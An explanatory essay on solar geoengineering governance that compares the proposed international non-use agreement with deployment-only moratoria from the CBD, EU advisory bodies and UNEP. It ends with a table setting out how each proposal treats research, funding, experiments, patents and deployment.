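# Banning solar geoengineering research versus barring only its deployment

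## Solar geoengineering and the steps from model to use

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight on a large scale to cool the Earth. Official reports usually call it solar radiation modification, or SRM. Nobody has yet used it to change the climate, and much of the political argument is about at which step between the first computer model and routine use governments should stop a technology they consider dangerous. Some scholars and governments want an international non-use agreement that would prohibit public funding, outdoor experiments and patents as well as use. Others, including the European Commission's scientific advisers, would let research continue but hold back deployment, meaning use on a large enough scale and for long enough to cool the climate measurably.

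Banning solar geoengineering research would prevent money and expertise from building up behind the technology, but nobody would learn what the research would have shown, including any reasons never to use the technology. Governments that barred only deployment would keep that knowledge but would have to rely on their own restraint once the tools exist. How serious these drawbacks are depends first on how the methods work.

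### How reflecting sunlight would cool the Earth

The planet warms when it absorbs more energy than it sends back to space. Scientists call a change in this balance radiative forcing, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre. *One Atmosphere* (2023), a review of the field by nine scientists for the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), estimates that the Earth would have to absorb roughly 2 per cent less sunlight to cancel the warming from such a doubling.

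Researchers have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other method. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that turns into them, at 20–25 kilometres in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The usual candidate is sulphur dioxide, which forms fine droplets of sulphate. No rain falls at that height to wash the droplets out, so they stay up for one to three years while winds spread them around the globe. The equipment to lift large quantities that high does not exist, but the UNEP panel knew of no technical obstacle that would rule out building it, and some scientists think engineers could develop it in under ten years.

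In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet's average temperature fell by about 0.3–0.5°C over the following two years. The eruption is strong evidence that the basic mechanism works but weaker evidence about the details, because natural variations such as El Niño make its effect harder to measure and because a single burst fades before the oceans have fully responded. A deployment would have to repeat the burst indefinitely. The UNEP panel estimated that 8–16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about one Pinatubo annually, would lower the global average temperature by 1°C. Larger injections might lower it by 2–5°C, though each extra tonne would have less effect than the one before.

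Marine cloud brightening works much lower in the atmosphere. Sprayers would release a fine mist of seawater over the ocean, and the salt crystals left after the water evaporated would drift up into low clouds. *Marine Cloud Brightening*, from the Centre for Climate Repair, explains that water condenses on the added crystals, which leaves the cloud with smaller droplets and a whiter surface (the Twomey effect). Ship exhaust already does this by accident, leaving bright tracks in marine clouds that satellites can see. The particles last only days, so the spraying could never pause for long, and whether it could cool the whole planet is much less certain. The University of Exeter's account of a Royal Society review describes stratospheric injection as easier to scale up and better understood.

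Neither method removes any greenhouse gas. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) concluded that such techniques could only mask the effects of warming. Carbon dioxide would continue to acidify the oceans. The cooling would also not match the warming in every region. In climate models, an even layer of particles thick enough to cancel all global warming overcools the tropics and leaves the poles too warm, though injecting at several latitudes reduces that mismatch. Sulphate would slow the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, perhaps by a couple of decades.

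Cost is unlikely to prevent deployment for long. The UNEP panel put the direct cost at tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling, with a lowest estimate of about 20 billion, not counting any damage deployment might cause. Many states, and perhaps some private actors, could afford that. The duration is more daunting, because limiting warming effectively would require operators to maintain the cooling for several decades to centuries, depending on how fast the world cuts emissions and removes carbon dioxide from the air.

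### Termination shock, mitigation deterrence and lock-in

A long commitment to solar geoengineering creates the risk of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large deployment stopped suddenly. The particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, but the carbon dioxide would remain. Warming that the particles had masked for decades would then arrive almost at once, too fast for many species to adapt. A gradual phase-out would probably avoid the worst effects.

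Mitigation deterrence, which many writers call moral hazard, occurs when emission cuts weaken because another remedy seems available. Governments and companies might cut emissions less because they expect a cheap fallback, or money and skilled people might move from cutting emissions to reflecting sunlight.

Lock-in occurs when money, careers and institutions make a technology hard to abandon. Laboratories need new grants, companies need customers, and officials who have built a programme have reasons to defend it. The worry is that each step would make the next harder to refuse, regardless of the evidence by then.

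These risks begin at different points. Termination shock requires a large deployment, so a rule that reliably prevents deployment also prevents termination shock. Mitigation deterrence and lock-in could start with a research grant or a paper reporting promising results, years before anyone builds an aircraft. People who worry most about those two risks have a reason to want a ban to apply from an early stage.

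### From indoor research to deployment

The UNEP panel divided the field into indoor research, small-scale outdoor experiments and large-scale operational deployment. It also described a range of sizes between small experiments and deployment. A rule could apply at any of these points.

*Indoor research* releases nothing into the open air. It covers theory, cost estimates, climate modelling, laboratory tests of candidate particles, the design of sprayers and injectors, and social science. Scientists have done this work for more than fifty years, mostly in universities and national climate centres. In the past two decades they have mostly used the same models that they use to project global warming. Indoor research still makes up most of the field. According to UNEP's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), funding for SRM rose from roughly 35 million US dollars in 2010–2014 to over 110 million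 in 2020–2024, and more than 98 per cent of it goes to institutions in high-income countries.

The British government is now the largest single funder of solar geoengineering research, SRM360 reported when the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced its grants in 2025. ARIA's £56.8 million programme supports 22 teams. *Exploring Climate Cooling*, by the programme's director, Symes (2026), describes a group in Bristol building drones to fly through volcanic plumes and another in the Philippines running focus groups with people who live below active volcanoes. Private organisations have also begun to plan research. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, by Gruener (2026) of the private organisation Reflective, presents a roadmap of 45 research activities meant to settle whether anyone could ever use stratospheric injection responsibly.

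*Small-scale outdoor experiments* release too little material to have a detectable effect on climate. The UNEP panel describes releases of a kilogram to a ton, lasting from minutes to about ten days. Researchers design them to study processes that a laboratory cannot reproduce, such as how particles clump, react and mix in real air. When the panel wrote, nobody had carried out such an experiment in the stratosphere. A British team planned to pump 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon, but cancelled the test in 2012 amid a dispute over patents and a lack of rules. Harvard University's SCoPEx project, which planned to release calcium carbonate from a balloon, called off a flight over Sweden in 2021 after local communities objected.

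Research on cloud brightening has gone further. In 2020 and 2021, researchers in Australia sprayed seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to see whether brighter clouds could protect coral from heat. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University, who leads the current work there, said that one of the team's fans produces 1,000 trillion droplets a second. He also said that without emission cuts, climate change would overwhelm the benefit to the reef after a couple of decades.

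ARIA now funds that project and four other outdoor experiments, all listed in its *Exploring Climate Cooling*. So far only one team has done outdoor work with the agency's money, by pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice in northern Canada, where it freezes and thickens the ice. A British group hopes to put a weak electric charge on patches of fog about the size of a tennis court in the winter of 2027/28, and another may spray seawater from the British coast in bursts of five to ten minutes, in 2028 at the earliest. The fifth would fly milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring it all back. ARIA classes this as an outdoor experiment although it releases nothing, so even the boundary between indoor and outdoor experiments has to be defined. The effects of all five must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

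*An intermediate test* would be larger than any of these and smaller than a full deployment. ARIA's conditions exclude it. It is the hardest step for a rule to deal with, because a test large enough to measure climate effects would be hard to distinguish from a deployment. Temperature and rainfall vary naturally from year to year, which would hide the effects of a short or weak injection. The UNEP panel noted that the regional effects of a gradual deployment might become detectable only after a decade, and those of an abrupt one within a few years. Measuring the climate's response would therefore require large injections over a long period, and the near-term response would be the same as in the opening years of a deployment. A small experiment can show how particles behave, but not how cooling the planet would affect the monsoon.

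*Deployment* would be planetary in scale and last for years to decades. No government does it, and ARIA states that it funds neither deployment nor research to facilitate it. A few companies are more willing. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reported that Stardust, a US-Israeli start-up which had raised 75 million dollars in total, was aiming to deploy stratospheric injection by the end of the decade. There is no settled procedure for deciding whether to allow deployment. The European academies whose experts reviewed the evidence for the Commission's advisers observed, in ALLEA's *Top Scientists Advise European Commission on Solar Radiation Modification Technologies*, that some uses would last for generations and need a strong global framework, and that it is unclear how anyone could create one.

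### Why "research ban" is a disputed label

The open letter *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* asks governments to stop funding the "development of technologies" for solar geoengineering, but states that the agreement "would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research as such". Scientists could still use public money to study volcanic plumes, cloud physics or the ozone layer. Journalists and critics often describe the proposal more broadly, as a ban on research. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), for example, summarises it as a call to end public funding for scientific research into the field.

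The label "research ban" has some basis, though. Even small outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering would become unlawful in the countries that signed. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, the political scientists who worked out the proposal, argue in *Solar geoengineering* (2022) that if enough governments declared non-use, that alone would reduce the incentive for further research. A modeller could still lawfully simulate aerosol injection but might struggle to find a funder. The label overstates what the agreement would forbid, but comes closer to describing the effect its proponents hope for on research dedicated to solar geoengineering.

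Rules described as barring "only deployment" usually bar some research too. Changemakr Asia reported that the Commission's advisers want a ban on large-scale outdoor work, with exemptions for limited outdoor research under certain conditions. In 2010, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a de facto moratorium that is not legally binding and excepts only small scientific studies. Some scientists and countries take a position between these and the non-use call. According to the United Nations (2025), they have asked for a moratorium on testing as well as deployment until researchers understand the risks better.

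These distinctions all divide the same range of activity, from general climate science to deployment. The non-use camp and the Commission's advisers agree about both ends of it. Neither would stop general climate science, and neither would allow deployment or a test large enough to resemble it. They disagree about publicly funded research aimed specifically at solar geoengineering, some of which small teams conduct outdoors. Most of ARIA's programme is research of this kind. If Britain joined a non-use agreement, ARIA's planned fog and seawater experiments would have to stop unless the agreement made an exception for them. Under the advisers' proposal, they could go ahead if they met the conditions.

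## What the non-use call would stop

The terms of the non-use agreement come from two texts published together in January 2022: a two-page open letter and an article in *WIREs Climate Change* by Biermann and fifteen colleagues. Over 630 academics now belong to the campaign's network, according to its page *This Initiative*, about ten times as many as launched the call. Both texts contain the same five one-sentence commitments. Whether these amount to a research ban depends largely on what counts as "development", which the letter does not define.

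### The five commitments

Governments that joined would prohibit their national funding agencies from supporting "the development of technologies for solar geoengineering", whether at home or through international institutions. This would cut off public money even for designing a nozzle or an aircraft on paper. Including international institutions would stop governments from funding the same work through a joint programme abroad. Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, a study of how existing law restricts other technologies, cite a US precedent in which successive governments since the 1990s have denied federal money to research on human cloning. A funding ban does not make the work itself illegal, so companies and foundations could still pay for it. Governments could still fund general climate science.

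Governments would also ban outdoor experiments of solar geoengineering technologies "in areas under their jurisdiction". The letter sets no minimum size, so even releasing a kilogram of particles would be unlawful. The ban would apply to experiments regardless of who funded them, and it is the only one of the five commitments that directly forbids private research. The campaign's launch press release, *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement* (2022), gave Harvard's halted balloon flight over Sweden as an example of the tests the campaign wanted to end worldwide. Laboratory work and outdoor measurements that tested no geoengineering technology would remain lawful, while ARIA's contained flight of mineral dust would be a borderline case.

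Patent offices would not grant patents on solar geoengineering technologies, including supporting ones such as equipment for converting aircraft to inject aerosols. An inventor could still develop such equipment but could not stop competitors from copying it, so investors would have less reason to pay for the work. The letter has no test for whether this would cover equipment with several uses. A high-altitude aircraft can carry scientific instruments as well as sulphur, though Gupta and colleagues think that governments could tell dedicated injection aircraft from others. Refusing patents could also increase secrecy, because patent applicants have to publish how their inventions work, and a company that cannot get a patent has more reason to keep its methods secret.

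Under the oddly narrow commitment on deployment, governments would undertake not to deploy solar geoengineering technologies "if developed by third parties". The phrase makes sense in context, since a government that had stopped supporting development would have only other people's technology to use. But read literally, it binds governments and not the companies on their territory. *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, by VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues, omits the qualification when summarising the proposal and has governments commit to "not developing or deploying" the technology at all. A treaty could require its members to pass laws against private deployment, but the letter does not mention this. The letter also gives no date or condition for ending the ban on use.

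Finally, governments would object to the "institutionalization" of planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. The letter's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The letter's phrase "including assessments by" the IPCC could mean that governments should oppose any IPCC assessment of the subject. The wording in the press release, "including within assessments", suggests that IPCC authors could review the science as long as nobody presented solar geoengineering as a policy option. Either reading would allow researchers to publish in journals.

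### What funding, patents and institutions add to a ban on experiments

Most solar geoengineering research takes place indoors, so banning only outdoor experiments would leave most of it unaffected. Engineers could still design aircraft with public money, patent the designs and wait for the politics to change. The funding commitment is meant to stop public agencies from paying for that preparation. The patent commitment reduces the reward for private investors, whom the funding commitment does not cover. Under the commitment on institutions, international bodies would refuse to treat solar geoengineering as a legitimate option, which would give companies less hope of finding customers and governments less hope of finding partners.

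The non-use campaign also hopes to influence people whom no treaty would bind. Its 2022 article asks universities, scientific associations and philanthropic foundations to declare publicly that they will not support development, according to *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering* (Bruggink, 2024), a master's thesis that analyses the campaign's texts. The stated aim is to make the technologies "increasingly unattractive for any serious research group to invest in", even in countries that do not sign. VanDeveer and colleagues think funders, national academies and civil society groups could establish such a norm before any treaty exists. They compare it with the campaign against landmines, which six non-governmental organisations began and governments later turned into a convention.

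Bruggink reports that Holly Buck, an academic who favours research, objected in 2022 that this would put "intense social pressure" on scientists. Serious groups might then avoid the subject for fear of criticism, even where the law allowed them to study it. The proposal is supposed to work through such pressure, though the campaign intends it to fall on development. A university that depends on public grants and its reputation would also feel the pressure more than a start-up with private investors or a military laboratory.

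### Which research would stay lawful

The letter exempts general climate research and states that its measures would not place broad limits on academic freedom. But it does not define where climate research ends and technology development begins, and some kinds of work do not fall clearly on either side.

Studies of volcanic eruptions would continue. Gupta and colleagues list volcanology, stratospheric research, the social sciences and the humanities among the fields that a prohibition could leave alone. The German Environment Agency, which supports a non-use agreement and whose president was one of the call's sixteen authors in 2022, recommends observing eruptions and running cloud-chamber experiments instead of releasing particles outdoors. But some eruption studies could be at risk because of who funds them. The Bristol group that is building drones to fly through volcanic plumes has its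 grant from ARIA's climate-cooling programme. A strict government might decide that this grant supports development, even though the same flights would be safe under an ordinary volcanology grant.

Social science is a simpler case because interviewing people about solar geoengineering, or studying who would control it, develops no technology. Nothing in the five commitments prevents a public agency from paying for such work, so ARIA's focus groups in the Philippines could continue under this reading.

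It is unclear whether the call would stop publicly funded climate modelling, and this matters more because modelling is such a large part of the field. The letter does not mention models. Simulating how the monsoon would respond to aerosols looks like climate research, but if the same team used the same model to find the best latitudes and heights for injection, it would be close to designing a deployment. Gupta and colleagues write that modelling of solar geoengineering could continue, depending on how strict governments chose to be. They also say that their study is not a blueprint for the 2022 proposal, so it shows what several of the campaign's leaders consider possible rather than what the letter requires. Negotiators would have to decide whether public agencies could pay for such simulations.

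Privately funded laboratory work would remain lawful, because the letter's funding commitment covers only national agencies and its ban on experiments covers only outdoor ones. The letter does not mention private money. A treaty could be stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that governments could require privately funded projects to report to an international clearing house. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids research aimed at making chemical weapons, as a possible model for solar geoengineering. A similar ban would cover private laboratories.

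The letter also does not mention research into detecting someone else's deployment. The best reading is that governments could fund it, since measuring particles in the stratosphere is atmospheric research and does not help anyone put them there. Inspectors would also need such measurements to enforce an agreement, for example on the fact-finding missions that Gupta and colleagues propose to establish whether a country or company has released particles without permission. However, scientists might want to release a known quantity of particles to check that their sensors work, and this could count as a banned experiment even though its purpose is enforcement. They would also need models of aerosol injection to work out which changes in the weather a deployment had caused, and it is still unsettled who may fund those models.

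Some outdoor work might also gain an exemption. The letter allows for exempting less dangerous methods, such as local changes to how much sunlight a surface reflects. Gupta and colleagues say a treaty could also permit local schemes to protect the Great Barrier Reef, subject to transparency rules. The German Environment Agency wants governments to adopt a binding general ban before they write any rules for field experiments, and says a non-use agreement should make clear that controlled experiments might later be possible on that basis. It doubts that small tests of stratospheric injection have enough scientific value to justify an exception now. An agreement with a route to permitted experiments would be looser than the one in the letter, which has none.

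### Why its authors would act before deployment

Biermann and colleagues argue for intervening this early because they think today's international institutions could not govern a planetary deployment "in a globally inclusive and just manner". Whoever ran one would influence the climate of every country. They think a fair system would have to give all countries effective control, including a collective veto for the most vulnerable. They see no evidence that the states able to build the technology would hand over that control, or would compensate poorer countries if something went badly wrong. In their view, the UN General Assembly and the UN's environmental bodies cannot guarantee fair control, and the Security Council lacks legitimacy because five countries hold vetoes.

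Gupta and colleagues tested this premise against existing voting systems. If every country had one vote, developing countries would hold about 130 of roughly 190 votes, and major powers would be unlikely to accept the outcomes. If votes reflected wealth or power, most developing countries would reject the system. No international body weights votes by vulnerability to harm. They conclude that a system acceptable to the United States, the European Union and most of the global South is implausible. They argue that a prohibition is easier to agree on because governments would only have to decide against the technology, not manage its use for generations.

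This supports a ban on use more directly than a ban on development. The call extends the case to development by arguing that some methods, once developed, would be cheap enough for a few powerful states to use against the wishes of the majority. It also warns that the prospect of geoengineering could weaken efforts to cut emissions well before deployment. *Solar Geoengineering Myths Debunked* (Stephens, Biermann and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the campaign, adds that more research cannot resolve the social and political risks. Experiments cannot settle who should control the planet's temperature, for example. The note also argues that research programmes build a constituency for deployment.

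These arguments also count against some indoor research, even if the letter leaves it lawful. At the launch, Biermann said that research on solar geoengineering would "delay and derail" climate policy, as quoted in Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*. The campaign's reasons for opposing the technology therefore count against more than its five commitments would stop, which helps explain why people disagree about what it wants. Even a friendly announcement from the University of Sydney, where one of the article's authors directs an institute, described the letter as a call for "a ban on research" (*Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering*, 2022).

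### Would later governments lack knowledge they need?

Someone could accept that solar geoengineering is ungovernable and still want governments to study it, if only to know how another country's deployment would affect their own. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for public research in their reply to the non-use proposal. They argue that rejecting public research and consultation in advance would deprive future policy-makers of "knowledge and capability" that would support informed decisions about limiting climate risk, possibly including a decision to reject solar geoengineering.

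They propose instead that governments assess solar geoengineering alongside the risks of climate change and of other responses, and govern research separately from deployment. They want researchers to treat uncertain and unwelcome results even-handedly, and many more countries to take part in the discussion. They would also use "normalization", the gradual acceptance of solar geoengineering as an ordinary subject for policy, to assess and govern it better. The non-use campaign exists largely to prevent that acceptance.

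The non-use agreement would leave room for some knowledge about solar geoengineering, and how much would depend on how governments treated modelling. Biermann and colleagues, who proposed the agreement, want it to prevent the development of capability, meaning working methods and equipment, because they do not trust later governments to use it fairly. Parson and colleagues count the absence of that capability as a loss. The disagreement is about how far to trust future governments, so more evidence about aerosols would not settle it.

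The campaign says critics exaggerate what the agreement would stop. In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues (2026) write that it targets "the specific development pathway" that turns research into a deployed technology, and would not ban atmospheric or climate science. The text of the letter supports them. But Parson and colleagues are worried about public research on solar geoengineering itself, not climate science in general, and the campaign concedes little on that point. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues criticise a May 2026 UNEP working paper for recommending more modelling and field research, and they say outright that the world does not need a global research programme.

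Duncan McLaren, who had worked on geoengineering for a decade and was among the letter's first signatories, took a middle position in Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023). He thought that more research could be valuable and that, if well governed, it might even change his mind about a ban. He signed because he saw American advocates pushing for larger research budgets ahead of public deliberation and international rules, which he expected to encourage further delay in cutting emissions. He called the proposal "not a perfect instrument" and warned that people could too easily mistake the funding commitment for a wider ban on research. He also preferred a moratorium to a permanent prohibition.

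McLaren also said he would keep urging the organisers to clarify which research they support. Gupta and colleagues partly did so the following year by publishing a list of permitted fields, but the list leaves the modelling of solar geoengineering to the discretion of governments. Bruggink, whose thesis Gupta supervised, still found the campaign's stance on research "somewhat ambiguous" in 2024.

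## Proposals that bar deployment and permit research

Under the non-use letter, governments would permit no outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering. In October 2010, governments had taken a less restrictive approach through the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. Its parties asked governments to prevent large-scale geoengineering, except for small scientific studies. Later proposals for a deployment moratorium broadly follow this approach but differ on which studies to permit, who should fund them and what would end the moratorium.

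### An exception for small studies

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* gives the full text of paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, which asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have considered its environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The request applies as long as the world lacks an effective and transparent system for controlling geoengineering. A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or removes carbon from the air, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. The decision therefore covers some methods of carbon removal as well as aerosols and cloud brightening.

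The research exemption covers only studies that take place in "a controlled setting" and are needed to gather specific data. Scientists must thoroughly assess a study's possible environmental effects beforehand and comply with Article 3 of the convention, which makes states responsible for environmental damage that activities under their control cause in other countries.

The parties did not define "controlled setting". A laboratory clearly qualifies, but a balloon in the open stratosphere may not. ETC Group (2010), a campaigning organisation that opposes geoengineering, read the exemption as permitting computer modelling. Umweltbundesamt (2019), the German Environment Agency, pointed out that the decision covers only activities that may affect biodiversity, so the smallest experiments generally fall outside it. The agency's reading fits the wording better, and it means that modelling needs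 no exemption either. But it has the awkward result that a team releasing a kilogram of particles would not have to carry out the prior assessment, because everyone would have assumed from the start that the release was harmless.

The decision has little legal force. In paragraph 8, the parties "invite" governments to consider the guidance, "according to national circumstances and priorities". A government that considered it and then ignored it would have done what the parties asked. The decision also does not address research funding or patents.

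The parties reaffirmed the paragraph in 2012. They added that no single geoengineering method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that they had no common understanding of which institution should regulate the field. They also asked governments to report what they had done to carry out the 2010 request, and the convention's secretariat sent reminders in 2013 and 2015. Very few governments replied, according to a later decision published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. The parties reaffirmed the moratorium again in November 2024, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

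### Publicly funded research, with permits

In 2023, the European Commission asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors for a more detailed policy, a request set out in the group's *Scoping paper* (2023). Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say* quotes the paper as calling deployment "an unacceptable risk for humans and the environment". The Commission therefore already opposed using the technology, and the harder question for the seven Advisors was what to do about research.

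Twenty experts reviewed the evidence for the EU's science advisers and disagreed about research. Johannes Quaas, a meteorologist who co-chaired the group, told Science|Business (*Step up geoengineering research, EU science advisers recommend*, 2024) that the natural scientists typically wanted more research, while some social scientists and governance experts wanted none. Aarti Gupta, one of the founders of the non-use campaign, was a member of the group.

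The Advisors published their opinion on 9 December 2024. Nebojša Nakićenović, their deputy chair, set out its five recommendations in slides for a public webinar in March 2025. The first is to cut emissions. The Advisors then ask for an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering to offset warming. They found too little evidence that it would avoid dangerous climate change, and they considered the uncertainties incompatible with the precautionary principle and the principle of doing no harm.

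The Advisors want the EU to negotiate a global system, under UN organisations, to govern both research and deployment of solar geoengineering. In those talks, the EU should oppose any deployment "in the foreseeable future". The Advisors want the treaty to address military use. They also want the EU to invest in satellites and other equipment that could detect undeclared deployment by a government or company.

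The treaty would include a research exemption with a permitting process, which the 2010 decision lacks. Officials would set conditions for "some limited outdoor SRM research" and weigh its environmental, social, economic and cultural effects before authorising it. According to SRM360's *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM*, research would qualify only if it posed no risk of local or cross-border harm to the environment or society. The Advisors would suspend large-scale outdoor experiments, which they define as those that risk significant harm beyond the site. Until a treaty existed, scientists in Europe would work under EU guidelines.

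The Advisors differ most clearly from the non-use campaign on research funding. They argue that only further research can reduce the uncertainties, and that public funding should support it. One reason they give is that European negotiators would need to understand how the technology works to broker an agreement about it, even if Europe never uses it. Privately funded projects would have to meet the same ethical requirements as public ones. The Advisors say the research should cover side effects on ecosystems and people, as well as governance and justice.

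Public money for this research would have to be additional to funding for research on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. That condition addresses one form of mitigation deterrence, the diversion of money, but it would be hard to enforce. Scientists told Science|Business that they struggle to separate solar geoengineering research from general climate modelling. If a national climate centre simulates aerosol injection with a model it maintains anyway, an auditor could not easily tell which budget funded the work. A large new programme like ARIA's would be much easier to check.

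The Advisors shared some of the campaign's concerns. They warned that outdoor trials could give the impression that solar geoengineering "might become a feasible option", and said that nobody should be able to use a research programme to move gradually into deployment. They proposed addressing these concerns with permits and ethical rules instead of a ban.

They also dealt with cooling credits, certificates that a company sells for releasing reflective particles. The US company Make Sunsets already sells them for small releases of sulphur dioxide. The recommendation is that the EU "oppose" the use of such credits in negotiations on how to implement climate agreements, which is narrower than the ban some news reports described. If the EU succeeded, governments could not count cooling credits towards their targets, but private customers could still buy them. None of the five recommendations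 mentions patents.

### A stricter opinion from the ethics group

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2024), a separate body of fifteen experts that advises the Commission, published its own opinion on the same day. In a joint summary of the two opinions, reproduced in ProClim's *Solar radiation modification (Scientific Opinion)*, both bodies call for a European moratorium, a negotiating position of non-deployment and research that is "rigorous, ethical and explicit about uncertainties". However, the full opinions differ considerably over how much research there should be.

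The ethics group would apply its moratorium to all experiments and uses that "could have effects beyond the specific locus of intervention". Any possible effect outside the site is enough, even a harmless one, whereas the Advisors' moratorium on experiments depends on a risk of significant harm. Smaller experiments could go ahead after vetting. The group also wants clear regulation and ethical oversight of research that aims at developing or deploying solar geoengineering, including work in laboratories and on computers.

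The group is much less willing than the Advisors to spend public money. "If research on SRM is to be funded in Europe at all", it says, the Commission should favour projects on its social, ecological and ethical aspects over projects on technical feasibility. That ranking would put ARIA's focus groups in the Philippines well ahead of its seawater sprayers. The group's reasoning resembles the non-use campaign's. It thinks investment in research could take money away from cutting emissions and become an incentive to experiment and deploy.

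The ethics group is also concerned about commercial interests. It asks the Commission to work with the European Patent Organisation to stop companies from using patents to build a market for solar geoengineering in the EU, but does not say how. This is weaker than the non-use letter, under which no patents would be granted. The group also says member states should stop research from becoming a lucrative business, except for research into detecting unauthorised deployment, an exception absent from the non-use letter.

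For the longer term, the group proposes an international treaty that penalizes members for breaking its rules. It also asks governments to treat any large-scale deployment as a breach of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming. Its positions on patents, public funding and the scope of its moratorium fall between those of the Advisors and the campaign.

### UNEP's verdicts in 2023 and 2026

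The panel behind UNEP's 2023 review advised against deployment but did not propose a formal moratorium, draft a prohibition or name a body to enforce one. Its members concluded that deployment "is not warranted at present" and that large-scale use in the near or medium term would be unwise. They added that this view might change if climate action remained insufficient. Press coverage such as Axios' *Scientists want near moratorium on geoengineering to cool climate* (2023) made the conclusion sound more like a rule.

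The panel asked for four things instead. An international body would regularly review the science and compare the risks of a world with solar geoengineering to those of a world without it. Governments would explore a shared framework for governing experiments and deployment. They would also consider broader rules for the stratosphere, which might cover rocket launches as well as aerosols. The panel was unanimous about this third proposal. The UN would promote a discussion that included many more people from developing countries.

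The panel took a lighter approach than the ethics group. It recommended no formal controls on indoor research beyond normal research principles, out of respect for academic freedom. Voluntary codes of conduct could encourage scientists to share data and report what they were doing.

The scientists disagreed about whether to govern small-scale outdoor experiments, which they attributed to different perceptions of the risk. Rules might stop small tests from leading to large ones. Supporters of the experiments hoped to discover harmful effects early and to help governments respond if someone else deployed the technology. Opponents feared that experiments would make deployment more likely and that a few rich countries would make the decisions. The panel generally agreed only that governing large-scale deployment would be valuable.

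UNEP returned to the subject in May 2026 with a preliminary working paper meant to encourage discussion. Its subtitle is "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". The summary of findings, which de Richter (2026) posted to a geoengineering discussion group, is more careful. It refers to the "current state of scientific knowledge" and describes the leading methods as deeply uncertain and not ready for deployment. It also calls for a comprehensive assessment and for research led from the regions most exposed to climate harm. It says research should be "a limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight and should not take attention or money from emission cuts.

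In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, several specialists objected to the report's subtitle. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work the report cites five times, said the major scientific assessments support the claim that the evidence is insufficient to justify deployment, but not the claim that it shows solar geoengineering is not viable. He said that if the public heard the second claim, African researchers would find it harder to get funding, while scientists in richer countries would continue their work.

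Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on climate governance, objected that viability is a judgement about policy as well as science. He also thought the subtitle misrepresented a paper that calls for substantially more research. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago criticised the paper's argument that solar geoengineering is not viable because it leaves the root cause of climate change untouched. He noted that adaptation does not address the root cause either, yet UNEP supports it.

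Quagraine's distinction is sound, and the summary of findings mostly follows it. Evidence too weak to justify deployment is a reason to wait, and possibly to do more research. Proof that the technology could not work would make most further research pointless. The subtitle omits the word "current", so it reads like a final verdict. Michael Thompson, who runs an organisation that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, wondered whether political pressure explained the difference, but said he did not know. The non-use campaigners, by contrast, objected that the paper recommended any more research.

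### The proposals compared

According to Erbach, the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental initiative that reported in 2023, also favours research and international dialogue on governance, together with a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, has a similar position.

The table compares these proposals with the non-use call. A dash means that the recommendations do not address the point. For the Overshoot Commission, it means that Erbach's summary does not address it.

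| Proposal | Indoor research | Public money | Small experiments | Large experiments | Patents | Deployment | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD decision X/33 (2010) | Allowed | – | Allowed in a controlled setting, after assessment | Governments asked to prevent them if they may affect biodiversity | – | Governments asked to prevent it | No date; lasts until science and controls are adequate |
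| UNEP panel (2023) | Voluntary codes only | – | Panel divided on governance | Hard to tell from deployment | – | "Not warranted at present" | Regular international assessment |
| Climate Overshoot Commission (2023) | Favoured | – | – | Moratorium | – | Moratorium | – |
| Chief Scientific Advisors (2024) | Encouraged, with ethical rules | Yes, if additional to other climate research | Allowed with a permit | Moratorium | – | Moratorium | Every 5–10 years |
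| Group on Ethics (2024) | Regulated, with ethical oversight | "If at all", with ethical and social questions first | Allowed after vetting if effects stay on site | Moratorium | Not to be used to build a market | Moratorium | Regular; needs proof of safety and need |
| UNEP working paper (2026) | Limited inquiry with oversight | Must not divert money from emission cuts | Limited inquiry with oversight | – | – | Not ready | Comprehensive assessment, no date |
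| Non-use call (2022) | Lawful, but modelling unclear | None for developing technology | Banned | Banned | Refused | Barred | None |

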